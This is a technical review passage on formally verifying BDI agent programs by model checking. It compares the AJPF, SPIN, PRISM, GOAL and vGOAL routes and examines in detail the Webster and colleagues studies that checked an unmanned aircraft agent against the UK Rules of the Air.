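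Joining the two proofs requires the further assumption that the navigation software keeps sending commands, because the interceptor in the Dafny model outputs a velocity only when a new command arrives. If the navigation software froze while the robot was moving, the proof would not guarantee that the interceptor sent a zero velocity. The agent and the navigation software also share a laser sensor, so one fault could affect both. Benjumea and colleagues accept that stopping near a hazard may not be safe, and they leave guarantees about the whole system to future work.

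*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) shows how a monitor can enforce an assumption as well as check it. The simulated robot has an arm on a mobile base, each with its own control software. The monitor allows the base to drive only when the arm is in a safe position, and rejects new arm movements while the base is driving. It does this without changes to either set of control software.

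The monitor can reject a task request before the robot accepts it, but after that it has to cancel the task, because blocking the progress reports would only hide the movement from the program that requested it. Paltrinieri and Ferrando did not verify a BDI agent, but an agent's proof could use an assumption enforced in this way. The approach works only for events that software controls, such as the movement of the robot's arm, and not for events such as a person walking in front of the robot.

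### Whether the hard part has moved into the assumptions

An obvious objection to this method is that it proves only the easy part, which is that the agent follows its plans. It assumes the harder parts, such as a satellite's controllers reaching the right position or a car's sensors measuring distance correctly, and these may matter more to safety. Dennis and colleagues reply that their method at least states these assumptions openly instead of hiding them in a model's code. A control engineer can test the assumption "planning succeeds" without understanding the agent.

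The reply is convincing for assumptions that appear in the formula, but several of the assumptions above do not. The rule that percepts change only when the satellite's agent acts is in the environment model's code, and the platoon's durations are in hand-built automata. Someone who read only the formulas for the nuclear robot would not learn which percepts the checker supplied. Generating the environment model from a written description, as Ferrando and colleagues do, would make such choices explicit.

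Even a clearly stated assumption may be false. Dennis and colleagues doubt anyone could guarantee that a satellite always reaches its position, and suggest combining their proofs with estimates of how often each component works. Without those estimates, the proof shows what the agent does when its assumptions hold, but not how often the satellite succeeds. Judging such a proof requires the environment model's code and the evidence for each assumption, as well as the formulas.

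## Running a model checker on an agent program

To generate the agent states that a model checker searches, an engineer can translate the agent program into the checker's own language, run the program inside the checker, or have the agent language's interpreter list the states. This choice determines which software has to be correct for the checker's verdict to be correct.

### Translating the program

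SPIN is a model checker that Bell Laboratories developed in the 1980s. It accepts models written in a language called Promela. To check BDI agents with SPIN, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) defined AgentSpeak(F), a variant of AgentSpeak(L), and showed how to translate its programs into Promela. They wrote the properties to be checked in a simplified BDI logic.

Promela has no built-in constructs for beliefs or intentions, so the translation has to encode them and the reasoning cycle in ordinary variables and control flow. An error in the encoding changes the agent being checked. For example, if the translator changed when percepts become beliefs, the translated delivery drone could accept a parcel after a battery warning.

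In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) describe such translations as tedious and error-prone, and the resulting models as very difficult to understand. Two of them had worked on AgentSpeak(F). Mistranslations are also harder to notice when the model is hard to read, and every new agent language needs its own translator.

Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2004) instead translated AgentSpeak into Java and checked the result with Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker that executes Java programs. This avoided Promela but still required a translator.

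### Building an interpreter that the checker can run

AJPF, which produced most of the proofs in the previous two sections, extends JPF. It runs an interpreter for the agent language and explores the ways the interpreter can execute the agent's plans. The interpreters are built with the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a set of Java classes that supplies belief bases, plan libraries, intentions and common rules, such as those for selecting a plan. To support a new language, a programmer arranges these rules into a reasoning cycle and writes any that are missing.

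The checker evaluates the property operators by inspecting these classes directly. For example, AIL keeps no separate list of goals, so the checker evaluates G p by searching the agent's intentions for a commitment to p.

Dennis and colleagues built an interpreter for GOAL in about two weeks. It represents GOAL's actions as AIL plans, which is not how the published language defines them. They did not prove that the two versions behave the same, though they expected such a proof to be manageable.

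Luckcuck and colleagues see the main benefit of AJPF as checking the code that the agent will run in operation. This benefit depends on deploying the agent with the AIL interpreter. Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, compare switching interpreters to switching between C compilers, but also say that a language's standard interpreter is often faster, easier to use and more up to date. A team that verified a GOAL agent in AIL and then deployed it with the standard GOAL interpreter would still have to show that both interpreters run the program in the same way.

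Sometimes the model checker is run on a rewritten version of the original program. The consequence engine described in the section on properties, which picks the least harmful action, originally ran as a Python program on small robots. To check it with AJPF, Dennis and colleagues had to reimplement it in Java and replace the physical arena with a finite grid, so their proof does not cover the Python program.

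### How AJPF searches

AJPF searches for a run that breaks the property. For the three-state drone in the first section, the property was □(B battery_low → ◇ I return). A run breaks it if the drone at some point believes that its battery is low and from then on never intends to return:

◇(B battery_low ∧ □¬I return).

AJPF represents this negation as a Büchi automaton, a small state machine that reads an endless run one state at a time. For this property, the automaton needs only two positions:

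- **Watching.** The automaton can stay here whatever it reads. If the drone believes that its battery is low and does not intend to return, the automaton can also move to Alarmed.
- **Alarmed.** The automaton can stay here only while the drone does not intend to return. Once the drone intends to return, the automaton has no move and the search abandons that branch.

A run violates the property exactly when the automaton can stay in Alarmed forever. Because the drone may still respond later, the automaton must allow both moves at a warning, and the search tries each.

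The program and the automaton then advance together:

1. A controller sets up the agents and their environment, and pairs the program's first state with Watching.
2. JPF executes the interpreter until more than one thing can happen next. The environment model may allow several combinations of percepts, or several agents may be ready to act. In the second case, as *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains, the checker creates a branch for each agent that is awake.
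3. JPF stores a backtrack point and takes one option.
4. AJPF evaluates the property's basic facts, such as B battery_low, in the new state and moves the automaton accordingly.
5. If the automaton has no move, or the search has already explored this pair of program state and automaton position, the search returns to the last backtrack point with an untried option.
6. If the run comes back to an earlier pair and the automaton was in Alarmed all the way round, the program can repeat the loop forever. AJPF reports the run as a counterexample.
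7. If no options remain, the property holds.

In the original drone, Warned leads only to Returning, so the automaton cannot stay in Alarmed and the search finds no violation. The faulty drone can go from Warned back to Cruising and stay there. In that run it never intends to return, so the automaton stays in Alarmed and AJPF reports the run.

JPF alone would not find this fault. To avoid repeating work, it abandons a run as soon as it reaches a program state it has already visited, but a run that breaks an "eventually" property typically does so by looping through those states. AJPF therefore records the states and transitions as a graph outside the program that JPF is executing and searches that graph for loops, where it can revisit a state without executing the Java code again.

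### What counts as one state

The word "state" refers to something different at each level of this process:

| Level | What one state contains |
|---|---|
| The running program | A snapshot of the Java program's memory and of the point each thread has reached. It includes the agents' beliefs, intentions and messages, the environment model and the interpreter's own data |
| AJPF's graph | The number JPF gave the snapshot, and whether each basic fact in the property is true there |
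| The search | A state of the graph, paired with a position of the automaton |

Two snapshots remain separate states in the graph even if the property's facts have the same values in both. Dennis and colleagues give a small example with three consecutive states in which the one recorded fact is false. The snapshots differ in something that the property doesn't mention but that may affect what happens later.

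JPF can count one situation as many states if the snapshots contain irrelevant differences. A counter of the interpreter's steps would make every snapshot unique, so the search might never end. The same beliefs stored in a different order would also count as a different state. AIL's programmers therefore store sets in a standard order and mark some data for JPF to ignore.

Ignoring too much is more dangerous because it can hide a violation. Suppose a drone counts its failed landings and gives up after three. If a programmer told JPF to ignore the counter, the second attempt would look like a repeat of the first, and the search would never reach the state where the drone gives up. JPF also compares snapshots using hashes, which are numbers computed from their contents. Two different snapshots could have the same hash, though this is very unlikely.

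The interpreter updates the facts that AJPF reads at points chosen by its designer, usually after each complete reasoning cycle. According to Dennis and colleagues, the graph typically gains a state only when the program reaches a choice between agents or between random options. If an agent gains and loses a belief between two recorded points, the belief does not appear in the graph. A check of □¬B bad could then pass even though the agent briefly believed that something bad was happening. AJPF's property language has no operator for "in the next state", partly because it is unclear what counts as a step.

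### Exporting AJPF's graph

AJPF can also write its graph to a file for another checker. In Promela, each state becomes a label, a list of true and false values, and a jump to one of the next states. This route does not require a description of the reasoning cycle in Promela, as AgentSpeak(F) does, because JPF has already executed the cycle.

One reason to export the graph to another checker is greater confidence that the checker is correct. JPF's open-source release could not check temporal properties, so AJPF's developers added their own search. They report much less assurance that this search is correct than there is for SPIN, which has been developed and used for decades. AJPF also ran out of stack memory while building the automaton for a five-assumption property of a satellite leader, whereas SPIN checked the same property on the exported graph. Another reason to export is to check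 probabilistic properties, which PRISM supports and AJPF does not.

Exporting the graph to SPIN has drawbacks. When AJPF checks ◇p itself, it can stop following a run as soon as p becomes true, but a graph meant for several properties has to include every run in full. The graph also contains only the facts the engineer listed before generating it, so a property about a new fact requires a new graph. A certification authority may also want evidence that both AJPF and SPIN are reliable.

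### Letting the language's own interpreter generate the states

In 2010, Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk built a checker for GOAL that searches a program's states, using a GOAL interpreter to compute which states can follow each one. This avoids translating the program into another language or storing the general Java states that JPF requires. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, report that the GOAL checker was the most efficient of three checkers, including AJPF, on a block-stacking problem. However, its developers tested it only on single agents, and it has no techniques for reducing the number of states.

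Yang and Holvoet also start from an interpreter, but pass the states to established model checkers. Their language, vGOAL, is a version of GOAL for specifying safe decisions, and its interpreter can control robots directly. In their example, three mobile robots in a warehouse carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off station. A fourth agent allocates locations so that the robots do not collide.

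The translator works as follows:

1. It starts from the agents' initial beliefs and goals.
2. For each new state, it calls the interpreter's decision procedure to find every action the agents could take and the state each would produce.
3. It records these transitions and repeats the process until it finds no new states.
4. It writes the result as an input file for NuSMV, a general model checker. To use Storm, a probabilistic checker, it first adds the probabilities of the actions' outcomes.

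A vGOAL state contains each agent's beliefs and current goal, but not the goals that follow it. A robot with one delivery left can therefore be in the same state as a robot with three left. The graph may then contain runs with more deliveries than anyone requested. These extra runs cannot make the checker miss a violation of an "always" property, but they could make it wrongly report that a robot might never finish its deliveries.

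Yang and Holvoet prove that the graph and the vGOAL specification are bisimilar, meaning that their initial states match, the same facts hold in matching states, and every step from a state in one has a matching step in the other. They prove a similar result for the probabilistic version. Other approaches either lack such a proof or don't need one because they execute the program itself.

The proof shows that the algorithm follows vGOAL's semantics, assuming that the interpreter does too, since the algorithm calls the interpreter to find each next state. It does not cover the last step, which translates the graph into the languages of NuSMV and Storm. The proof also covers only the algorithm on paper, not the released code. As printed, the algorithm looks for final states in a set that it has just emptied, so it would never find any. The released code may not contain this mistake.

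### Properties about what is possible

AJPF's temporal formulas apply to every run. NuSMV also accepts formulas in CTL, a logic that can require that at least one run satisfies a property. An engineer can use CTL to check whether the warehouse robots can finish in some run, even if they can fail in others.

Yang and Holvoet check that some run reaches the end without errors. For NuSMV they write

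EG(non-errors → EF liveness),

where EG means "there is a run on which it is always true that", EF means "there is a run that eventually reaches", and liveness stands for having finished. For Storm they write

P > 0 [non-errors U (non-errors ∧ liveness)],

which requires a positive probability of finishing with no error on the way. They treat the two formulas as equivalent, and both gave the same verdict for the warehouse.

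Suppose a robot can finish only by passing through a docking error and recovering. The first formula holds because the robot can still finish from every state, but the second fails because no run finishes without an error. Only the second formula matches the requirement, which can be written in CTL as E[non-errors U (non-errors ∧ liveness)].

### What each verdict depends on

Every route relies on the environment model and on the formula being right. The rest differs:

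| Route | Software that has to be correct | Properties | Proof that the model matches the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak(F) to SPIN | The Promela translator and SPIN | "Always" and "eventually" properties in a simplified BDI logic | Apparently none |
| AJPF | The parser and AIL interpreter, JPF's Java machine and state matching, and AJPF's search | "Always", "eventually" and "until", over beliefs, goals, intentions, actions and percepts | Not needed if the deployed agent uses the same interpreter. None for AIL's version of GOAL |
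| AJPF with export | As for AJPF, but with the exporter and SPIN or PRISM in place of AJPF's search | The same with SPIN, and probabilities with PRISM | None for the exporter |
| GOAL's interpreter | The interpreter and its purpose-built checker | Those the purpose-built checker supports | Not needed if the deployed agent uses the same interpreter |
| vGOAL | The interpreter, the translator's code, the file writer, and NuSMV or Storm | CTL with NuSMV, and probabilities with Storm | Yes for the algorithm, but not for its code or the files |

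The deployed agent's platform must also behave as assumed in the verification. For example, a deployed Gwendolen agent runs on an ordinary Java virtual machine, while AJPF checks it on JPF's special one. If the two machines execute the same instruction differently, the proof may not apply to the deployed agent.

### Choosing a route

An engineer can choose a route by working through four questions.

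1. **Which interpreter will run the agent in operation?** A Gwendolen agent is best suited to AJPF, and a vGOAL agent to its own translator. For a single GOAL agent on its standard interpreter, a checker built on that interpreter gives the most direct evidence. For an AgentSpeak agent, the engineer can translate the program or rewrite it in Gwendolen and deploy the rewritten version. JACK is harder. It is written in Java, so AJPF could run it in principle, but someone would first have to define what counts as a JACK agent's belief and as one reasoning step. Dennis and colleagues expect that even small JACK programs might have too many states, because JACK lacks AIL's measures for reducing them.

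2. **What does the property say?** AJPF can check what always or eventually happens. To show that an agent has some way to succeed, the engineer needs CTL. To calculate how likely it is to succeed, the engineer needs PRISM or Storm.

3. **How many properties are there?** For one property, running AJPF directly avoids generating runs in more detail than necessary. For several properties about the same facts, generating the graph once and exporting it to SPIN saves time, because executing the Java program takes most of the effort.

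4. **Do the agents run on several machines?** AJPF checks one program on one machine. The engineer would have to model the network in Java, including any delays and lost messages that matter.

The nuclear rover would have a Gwendolen agent and several safety rules, so an engineer following this procedure would choose AJPF with export to SPIN. If the search is too large to finish, the engineer has to simplify the program or its inputs, which a later section covers.

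### Reading a counterexample

The shape of a counterexample depends on the property. If something should never happen, the counterexample is a finite run that ends when it happens, and the engineer works backwards from the last state. If something should eventually happen, the counterexample is a run that enters a loop in which it never happens, and the engineer has to find out why.

The counterexample for the five-plan drone in the section on BDI programs ends in a loop where the drone has delivered its parcel and does nothing forever. It has no intentions and no waiting events, so only a new event could make it return. The only plan that adopts the goal of returning is triggered by the event +battery_low, which cannot occur in the loop because the drone already believes battery_low.

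Before changing a plan, the engineer should rule out other explanations:

- **The formula may be wrong.** This would be the case for a drone that was correctly waiting at base to charge.
- **The inputs may be impossible.** The engineer should find each choice the environment model made and ask whether it could happen, including through a faulty sensor.
- **The interpreter may be responsible.** An instruction to drop a goal in another intention can leave a Gwendolen agent stuck under the published rules. The engineer should check whether the deployed interpreter does the same.
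- **The requirement may be unachievable.** The robot that protected people from a hole could not always save them, because the hole sometimes blocked its path.

In the last case, Dennis and colleagues changed the property instead of the robot. They added percepts for the danger and the safe path, which did not affect the robot's behaviour but let the property refer to them. The next section describes a counterexample involving an unmanned aircraft's beliefs about its fuel, which needs the same kind of diagnosis.

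## Checking an unmanned aircraft agent against the Rules of the Air

A manufacturer who wants approval for a crewed aircraft has to produce evidence about the machine but not the pilot, because regulators assume that a qualified crew will fly it. If a program takes over the pilot's decisions, someone has to produce evidence about the program too. Between 2011 and 2014, Webster, Fisher, Cameron and Jump, at the University of Liverpool and Daresbury Laboratory, tried to produce some of this evidence by model checking. They checked whether a BDI agent's choices follow the Rules of the Air, which human pilots have to follow. The proof about taxi clearance in the first section comes from this work.

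### Three rules in SPIN

Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), started with three of the UK's rules:

- When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left, unless it has other instructions.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

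The full rules run to about 15,000 words. Webster and colleagues left out rules with specific heights or distances, which their model did not represent, and rules that depend on ideas such as likelihood or another pilot's intention. They liked the first two rules partly because they can conflict, as when an aircraft is about to turn left near an aerodrome and another appears head-on.

After consulting researchers at the aerospace company BAE Systems, they wrote a simple controller in Promela, SPIN's modelling language. It follows rules such as "if an aircraft is approaching head-on, turn right" and has no goals or intentions. The model has four parts:

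- The Executive makes the decisions and records the direction and the stage of the flight.
- The sensor unit reports approaching objects.
- The navigation manager asks for changes of heading.
- Air traffic control grants or refuses permission to taxi.

The model includes no airspace or physical aircraft, and its sensor unit and navigation manager send alerts at arbitrary moments. All three rules held, and the checks took milliseconds.

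### The 44-plan agent

Webster and colleagues then wrote the Executive as a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans and moved the other three parts into the agent's Java environment. AJPF took minutes or hours to check each rule. The table gives both sets of formulas, with shortened names.

| Rule | Controller, checked with SPIN | Agent, checked with AJPF |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right when head-on | □(approaching → direction = right) | □(B approaching → B direction(right)) |
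| Turn left near an aerodrome | □((change_heading ∧ ¬approaching ∧ near_aerodrome ∧ ¬told_otherwise) → ¬(direction = right)) | □((B change_heading ∧ B near_aerodrome ∧ ¬B told_otherwise) → ¬B direction(right)) |
| Taxi only with clearance | □(state = taxiing → have_clearance) | □(B taxiing → B clearance_given) |

The SPIN version of the aerodrome rule makes an exception for an approaching object, so the controller may turn right to avoid it, but the AJPF version has no such exception. Suppose the agent is changing heading near an aerodrome, with no other instructions, and comes to believe that an object is approaching. The head-on formula then requires it to believe that its direction is right, which the aerodrome formula forbids. No agent can satisfy both formulas in that state, yet Webster and colleagues report that theirs satisfied both throughout.

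One explanation is that the agent never held all those beliefs at once. If both alerts arrive together, its plan is to deal with the object and ignore the request to change heading, so it may never record that it is changing heading. But an aircraft could already be turning left when the object appears. In that case, the SPIN controller interrupts the turn and resumes it later. If the Gwendolen agent can get into the same situation, the printed formula must be missing a condition.

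To see whether AJPF would catch a typical programming mistake, Webster and colleagues planted one. The correct plan for receiving both alerts is

+!makeDecision(objAppr, changeHeading) : {B normalFlight} ← +!handleObjAppr

The body of the faulty version ends with a second goal, +!handleChangeHeading. With this plan, the agent turns right to avoid the object, then turns left to follow its route while it still believes the object is approaching. AJPF reported a violation of the head-on formula.

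This was a worthwhile test, because it established that the formula can fail. But the printed plans suggest another mistake that the formula would miss. The sensor unit's alert reaches the agent as the belief su(objAppr). The agent adds the separate belief that an object is approaching in its avoidance plan, after it has already changed its direction to right. If a programmer deleted the avoidance plan, the agent would ignore every alert, never acquire the second belief and pass the check. A formula that begins with the alert would catch this:

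□(B su(objAppr) → ◇B direction(right)).

The paper prints only eight of the 44 plans, so another plan may add the belief earlier.

### Turning left to avoid a collision

Obeying the head-on rule can cause a collision. If the other aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, which would take it to the same side as an agent that obeys the rule by turning right. A sensible pilot would turn left too, so that the aircraft move apart.

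Webster and colleagues changed the sensor unit to report which way the other aircraft intended to turn, and added plans that make the agent turn the same way. If the intention is unknown, the agent turns right. They replaced the head-on formula with three formulas, one for each case. The one for a right turn is

□((B approaching ∧ B intention(right)) → B direction(right)).

The agent satisfied all three, as well as the aerodrome and clearance rules.

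Webster and colleagues see no real conflict with the Rules of the Air, because pilots have to apply the rules with "airmanship", the judgement expected of a competent pilot, which sometimes means breaking a rule to stay safe. The argument is reasonable, but the proof does not establish that the new agent is safer than the old one. If the other pilot drops the left wing, then remembers the rule and turns right, an agent that has already turned left will be on the same side. The risk depends on how accurately the sensors detect the other pilot's intentions, and the check assumes that their reports are correct.

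### A sensor that misses aircraft

Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a technical report from 2011, describe an earlier agent with 36 plans and a version of the simple controller with an imperfect sensor. (The report also prints the agent's clearance formula with a stray "not", which would allow the agent to taxi only if it did not believe it had clearance. The conference paper has the correct formula.)

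They wrote this version of the controller for PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities, and gave the sensor a 5% chance of missing an approaching object. They then asked how likely it is that

□(approaching → state = emergency_avoid)

holds throughout a run. PRISM returned 0.867, noticeably lower than the sensor's accuracy of 95%.

Webster and colleagues do not explain the difference. A likely reason is that a run can include several encounters, and a single miss violates the formula. If misses are independent, the probability of no misses is 0.95² ≈ 0.90 over two encounters and 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 over three.

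They describe the result, 0.867, as the share of runs with an approaching object in which the aircraft turns right. However, the query covers all runs, and the formula holds automatically in any run without an object. The share among runs with an object can therefore be lower than 0.867, but not higher.

A numerical result is useful to a regulator because aviation safety requirements limit how often dangerous failures may happen. But those limits are usually rates per flying hour, and this result is a probability per run of a simplified model. Converting between them would require data on how often aircraft meet. Webster and colleagues also left out false alarms, which they considered less of a problem for the head-on rule. Near an aerodrome, though, a false alarm could make the aircraft turn right when it should turn left.

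### A virtual aircraft and 23 properties

The final study, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, covers a more capable agent. The agent, written in Gwendolen, flies a virtual aircraft called VEC123 through simulated UK airspace and manages the whole flight, from waiting on the ramp at one airport to parking at another.

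The agent polls seven subsystems in turn for information: air traffic control, the detect-and-avoid sensor, environmental reports, fuel, navigation, the route planner and the vehicle's own status. Because the agent decides when to poll, the subsystems cannot overwhelm it with messages, and the checker has fewer states to search. A separate flight control system operates the engine and control surfaces.

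Of the 23 properties, eight come from the Rules of the Air and fifteen from airmanship, which Webster and colleagues investigated by interviewing experts. The total overstates the variety. Seven properties require only that the agent keeps polling a particular subsystem, and three rules about collisions share one formula:

□(B intruder_aircraft → ◇B flight_phase(emergency_avoid)).

The first of these rules is about turning right. The second makes the commander responsible for avoiding collisions even when air traffic control has cleared the flight, and the third forbids flying dangerously close to another aircraft.

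The shared formula does not mention turning right. Once the agent enters the emergency-avoid phase, the planner calculates a route around the intruder and the flight control system follows it. Webster and colleagues assume that both work correctly. If the planner calculated a route to the left, the proof about the agent would still hold.

Webster and colleagues argue that the formula is adequate because, in this design, entering the phase is all the agent can do to avoid a collision. Fisher told Muehlhauser, in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, that separate modules do the planning and the agent decides between the options they produce. This deliberate separation keeps the agent small enough to verify, but evidence that the aircraft obeys the head-on rule would also require checking the planner, which Webster and colleagues did not do.

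The agent must also detect the intruder. According to Webster and colleagues, it polls the detect-and-avoid sensor only while cruising or avoiding another aircraft. VEC123 is also airborne during part of take-off and while approaching the runway, when a human pilot would be expected to keep looking out. If an intruder appeared then, the agent would not acquire the belief intruder_aircraft, so it would satisfy the formula without reacting.

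### What the other properties require

Several of the other formulas are weaker or stronger than the requirements they represent.

| Requirement | What the formula requires | How the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Pay attention to air traffic control | The agent believes, again and again, that it has polled air traffic control | An agent that asked for instructions and ignored them would pass |
| Check the fuel before taxiing, cruising or approaching to land | When the agent orders the route, it has a belief about the fuel level | An agent that set off with too little fuel would pass |
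| Divert if a notice closes airspace on the route | After a notice, the agent eventually believes it has put a diversion into effect | An agent that recorded a diversion without ordering one would pass |
| Do not set off for a controlled aerodrome in poor weather if radio contact with it is impossible | If these conditions hold at the ramp, the agent believes it is at the ramp from then on | An agent that waited for the weather to clear and then left would fail |
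| Try to complete the mission until it is complete | The agent keeps the goal until it believes the mission is complete | An agent that gave up an impossible mission would fail |

Webster and colleagues fix the weakness in the diversion property with a stronger version that requires the agent to ask the planner for a new route, receive one and then order the planner to put it into effect. They also acknowledge that the mission property is strict. It does not allow an agent to abandon a mission that it believes is impossible, which a single-minded agent in Rao and Georgeff's sense would do.

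The polling property is □◇B polled(atc), where □◇ means "again and again, forever". An agent could satisfy it by polling once and never deleting the belief. Webster and colleagues rule this out by noting that their agent deletes its polling beliefs regularly. Someone reusing the property for another agent could also check that the belief is regularly deleted by adding □◇¬B polled(atc).

The agent reportedly passed the check for the weather rule. It may actually stay at the ramp forever after one bad forecast, which would be safe but not very useful. Otherwise, either the weather never improved in the environment model or bad conditions never occurred in it.

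Another property requires the agent to stop pursuing its mission after completing it. The goal is named completeMission in the printed formula but missionComplete in the printed program. With those names, an agent that never stopped would pass, because it would never have a goal named completeMission. The mismatch would also make the property about trying to complete the mission fail, but Webster and colleagues report that this property held, so the names probably matched in the actual check.

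### The fuel belief that stayed behind

Some of the properties failed when Webster and colleagues first checked them. They describe one failure in detail, for the property

□(B fuel(level, L, N) → ◇¬B fuel(level, L, N)).

Here L is the fuel level and N is the number of the message that reported it. (AJPF's published syntax has no variables, but Webster and colleagues say its property language treats capitalised names as variables.) The formula requires the agent to eventually delete any belief about its fuel level. If it kept an old belief, it could believe two different levels at once, use the wrong one and approve a route it had too little fuel for.

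They traced the fault as follows:

1. AJPF reported a violation, but its short error message did not identify the cause. They ran the check again in a slower mode that prints the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions at each stage.
2. In the violating state, the agent believed that it was waiting at the ramp at Sumburgh, its destination. It also had the belief fuel(level, 200, 2), meaning 200 litres according to the second message. The flight was over, but a fuel belief remained.
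3. They suspected the plans for approach and landing, which contain the last fuel check of the flight. But those plans do delete the belief, after using it to request a route to the ramp.
4. They then looked for every point at which the agent receives a fuel level. There were three: before taxiing out, before the approach and before taxiing in. The agent deleted the belief at only two of them. The missing deletion was at the start of the mission.
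5. They added the deletion to a plan that runs after the planner has returned the first taxi route. A new check, which took about two hours, found no errors.

The leftover belief came from the second message, even though the missing deletion followed the first. The printed plans suggest why. A plan's guard matches any stored fuel belief, and its body deletes whichever one the guard matched. If the first belief is still stored when the second arrives, the next deletion may remove the first and leave the second. The final state would then point to the wrong part of the program, as it did here.

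Simulated flights had missed the fault because the virtual aircraft always had plenty of fuel, so a wrong fuel level never led to a bad decision. A test could have exposed it only with an aircraft near Sumburgh that had too little fuel to approach and land. Unlike the planted priority error, this was a real mistake, and it is the best evidence in these studies that model checking can find faults that simulation misses.

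The check revealed the fault because someone had thought to require the agent to delete old fuel beliefs. The Rules of the Air don't include this requirement, and the three properties about checking fuel before each stage might not have revealed the fault, because an out-of-date belief about fuel could still satisfy them.

The formula is also too weak to rule out the hazard. An agent that collected several fuel levels during the flight and deleted them all after landing would satisfy it. A more direct property would be that the agent never believes two different fuel levels at the same time.

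### The 500-foot rule

One rule forbids flying within 500 feet of "any person, vessel, vehicle or structure". Webster and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is about low flying, but they assume that 500 feet is also a sensible minimum distance between aircraft. Their first property for the rule covers only the agent's reaction. It requires that if the sensor warns of an aircraft within 500 feet during flight, the agent eventually enters the emergency-avoid phase.

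Checking the distance itself requires an environment model that includes the positions of the aircraft. Webster, Cameron and colleagues built such a model in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation* (2012), and the 2014 paper reuses it. They took an agent with 23 plans and kept only those it needs to avoid other aircraft. The model tracks the speed, heading and position of two aircraft at the same constant altitude.

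In the only encounter they checked, an intruder flies straight at the agent's aircraft and never gives way. When the intruder comes within 20,000 feet (6,096 metres), the sensor alerts the agent, which orders the avoidance manoeuvre. The aircraft turns right, and turns back to the left once the intruder is out of range. Webster and colleagues copied the headings and timing from a recording of the same manoeuvre in a flight simulator. The property is

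□¬B separation_unsafe,

where the environment model supplies the belief if the distance falls below 500 feet. This belief is accurate by construction, so the result also covers the distance in the model.

With a fixed sensor range, AJPF has only one execution to check. Webster and colleagues argue that this check is still more than a test, because AJPF examines the property at every step and reports the history of any violation. But a simulation that logged the distance at every step would provide much the same evidence. They therefore had AJPF try all 1,001 whole-metre sensor ranges from 5,096 to 6,096 metres, and the property held in every case.

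These cases add less than their number suggests. In the first version of the model, the aircraft changes heading instantly. Suppose it turns through an angle θ when the intruder is at distance R. Let v be the aircraft's speed and u the intruder's. If both then fly straight until they have passed, the smallest distance between them is

d = R v sin θ / √(v² + u² + 2uv cos θ).

Only the sensor range R varies, so the smallest distance is proportional to it. The reported distances of 1,129 feet at a range of 20,000 feet and 944 feet at 16,700 feet fit this, since both are about 5.6% of the range. The shortest range is the worst case, so checking it alone would have covered the other thousand cases. The intruder's speed, heading and starting point could make a real difference, but they stayed the same throughout. Webster and colleagues suggest varying them in future checks.

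They also compared the model with the flight simulator at the longest sensor range:

| Source | Smallest distance between the aircraft |
|---|---|
| First model, with instant turns | 1,129 feet |
| Corrected model, turning at 0.83° per second | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

The first turn changes the heading by 10.6°, which takes about 13 seconds at the corrected rate, and the aircraft get closer during that time. Adding the turn rate reduced the gap between the model and the simulator from 309 feet to 109. Webster and colleagues suspect that part of the remaining gap arises because a real aircraft has to roll before it turns, which their model leaves out. They repeated the check with the corrected model, and the property again held for every sensor range.

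Both versions of the model kept the aircraft further apart than the simulator did, which is an error on the unsafe side. The model is therefore not an over-approximation of the simulator, and a property verified in the model may not hold in the simulator. For example, if the limit had been 850 feet, the corrected model would have met it at the longest range but the simulator would not have.

The simulator's 820 feet satisfies the 500-foot limit, but Webster and colleagues give no simulator figure for the shortest range. In the first model, shortening the range reduced the distance by 185 feet. The same reduction in the simulator would leave about 635 feet, and by the same reasoning the distance would fall to 500 feet at a range of roughly 14,300 feet. These rough estimates suggest that the agent meets the limit across the ranges checked, but with a much smaller margin than in the first model.

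A physical model also reduces coverage. If the sensor is just an alert that can be on or off, the checker can try both at every opportunity. In a model with positions, some alerts may never occur because the two aircraft never reach the positions that trigger them. Webster and colleagues recommend checking the same agent with several environment models, using simple ones to cover every alert and detailed ones to check properties about distance.

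### How much of a pilot's job the proofs cover

As in the JACK flight, an autopilot flies the aircraft and the agent makes the pilot's decisions. Fisher lists these decisions in a workshop presentation as where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. Dennis and colleagues ask whether an agent would make the same decisions as a human operator who had the same sensor information.

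The evidence indicates that VEC123's agent follows the Rules of the Air in a limited set of routine decisions. The agent starts taxiing only if it believes it has clearance, responds to an intruder alert while cruising, and asks for a new route when it learns of closed airspace. These results assume accurate sensors and a reliable planner and flight control system.

Webster and colleagues used the Rules of the Air and the interviews as a substitute for comparing the agent's choices with those of human pilots, and they checked the agent against only a small part of the rules. They mention a master's thesis in which Liu translated sixty of the rules into temporal logic, so many more could be checked in principle. Other rules are harder to express, such as the one requiring an aircraft to leave the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so", because AJPF has no clock with which to check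 for delay.

Airmanship is even harder to check. Webster and colleagues define it as including the judgement to break a rule when safety requires it, but the fifteen airmanship properties of 2014 cover routine duties such as checking the fuel and listening to air traffic control. The only verified case of breaking a rule is the 2011 agent's left turn, in a situation for which a programmer had already written plans. The proofs provide no evidence about how an agent would handle an emergency that nobody had anticipated, and handling such emergencies is one of the main reasons for having a pilot.

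The 2014 study also assumes that a remote pilot can take control at any time. None of the properties refers to this pilot or covers what happens when control passes between the pilot and the agent. Webster and colleagues point out that a remotely piloted aircraft becomes fully autonomous, at least briefly, whenever it loses its communication link. An agent like VEC123's would be most useful then, but the pilot could not override it.

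## State-space explosion and the size of program that can be checked

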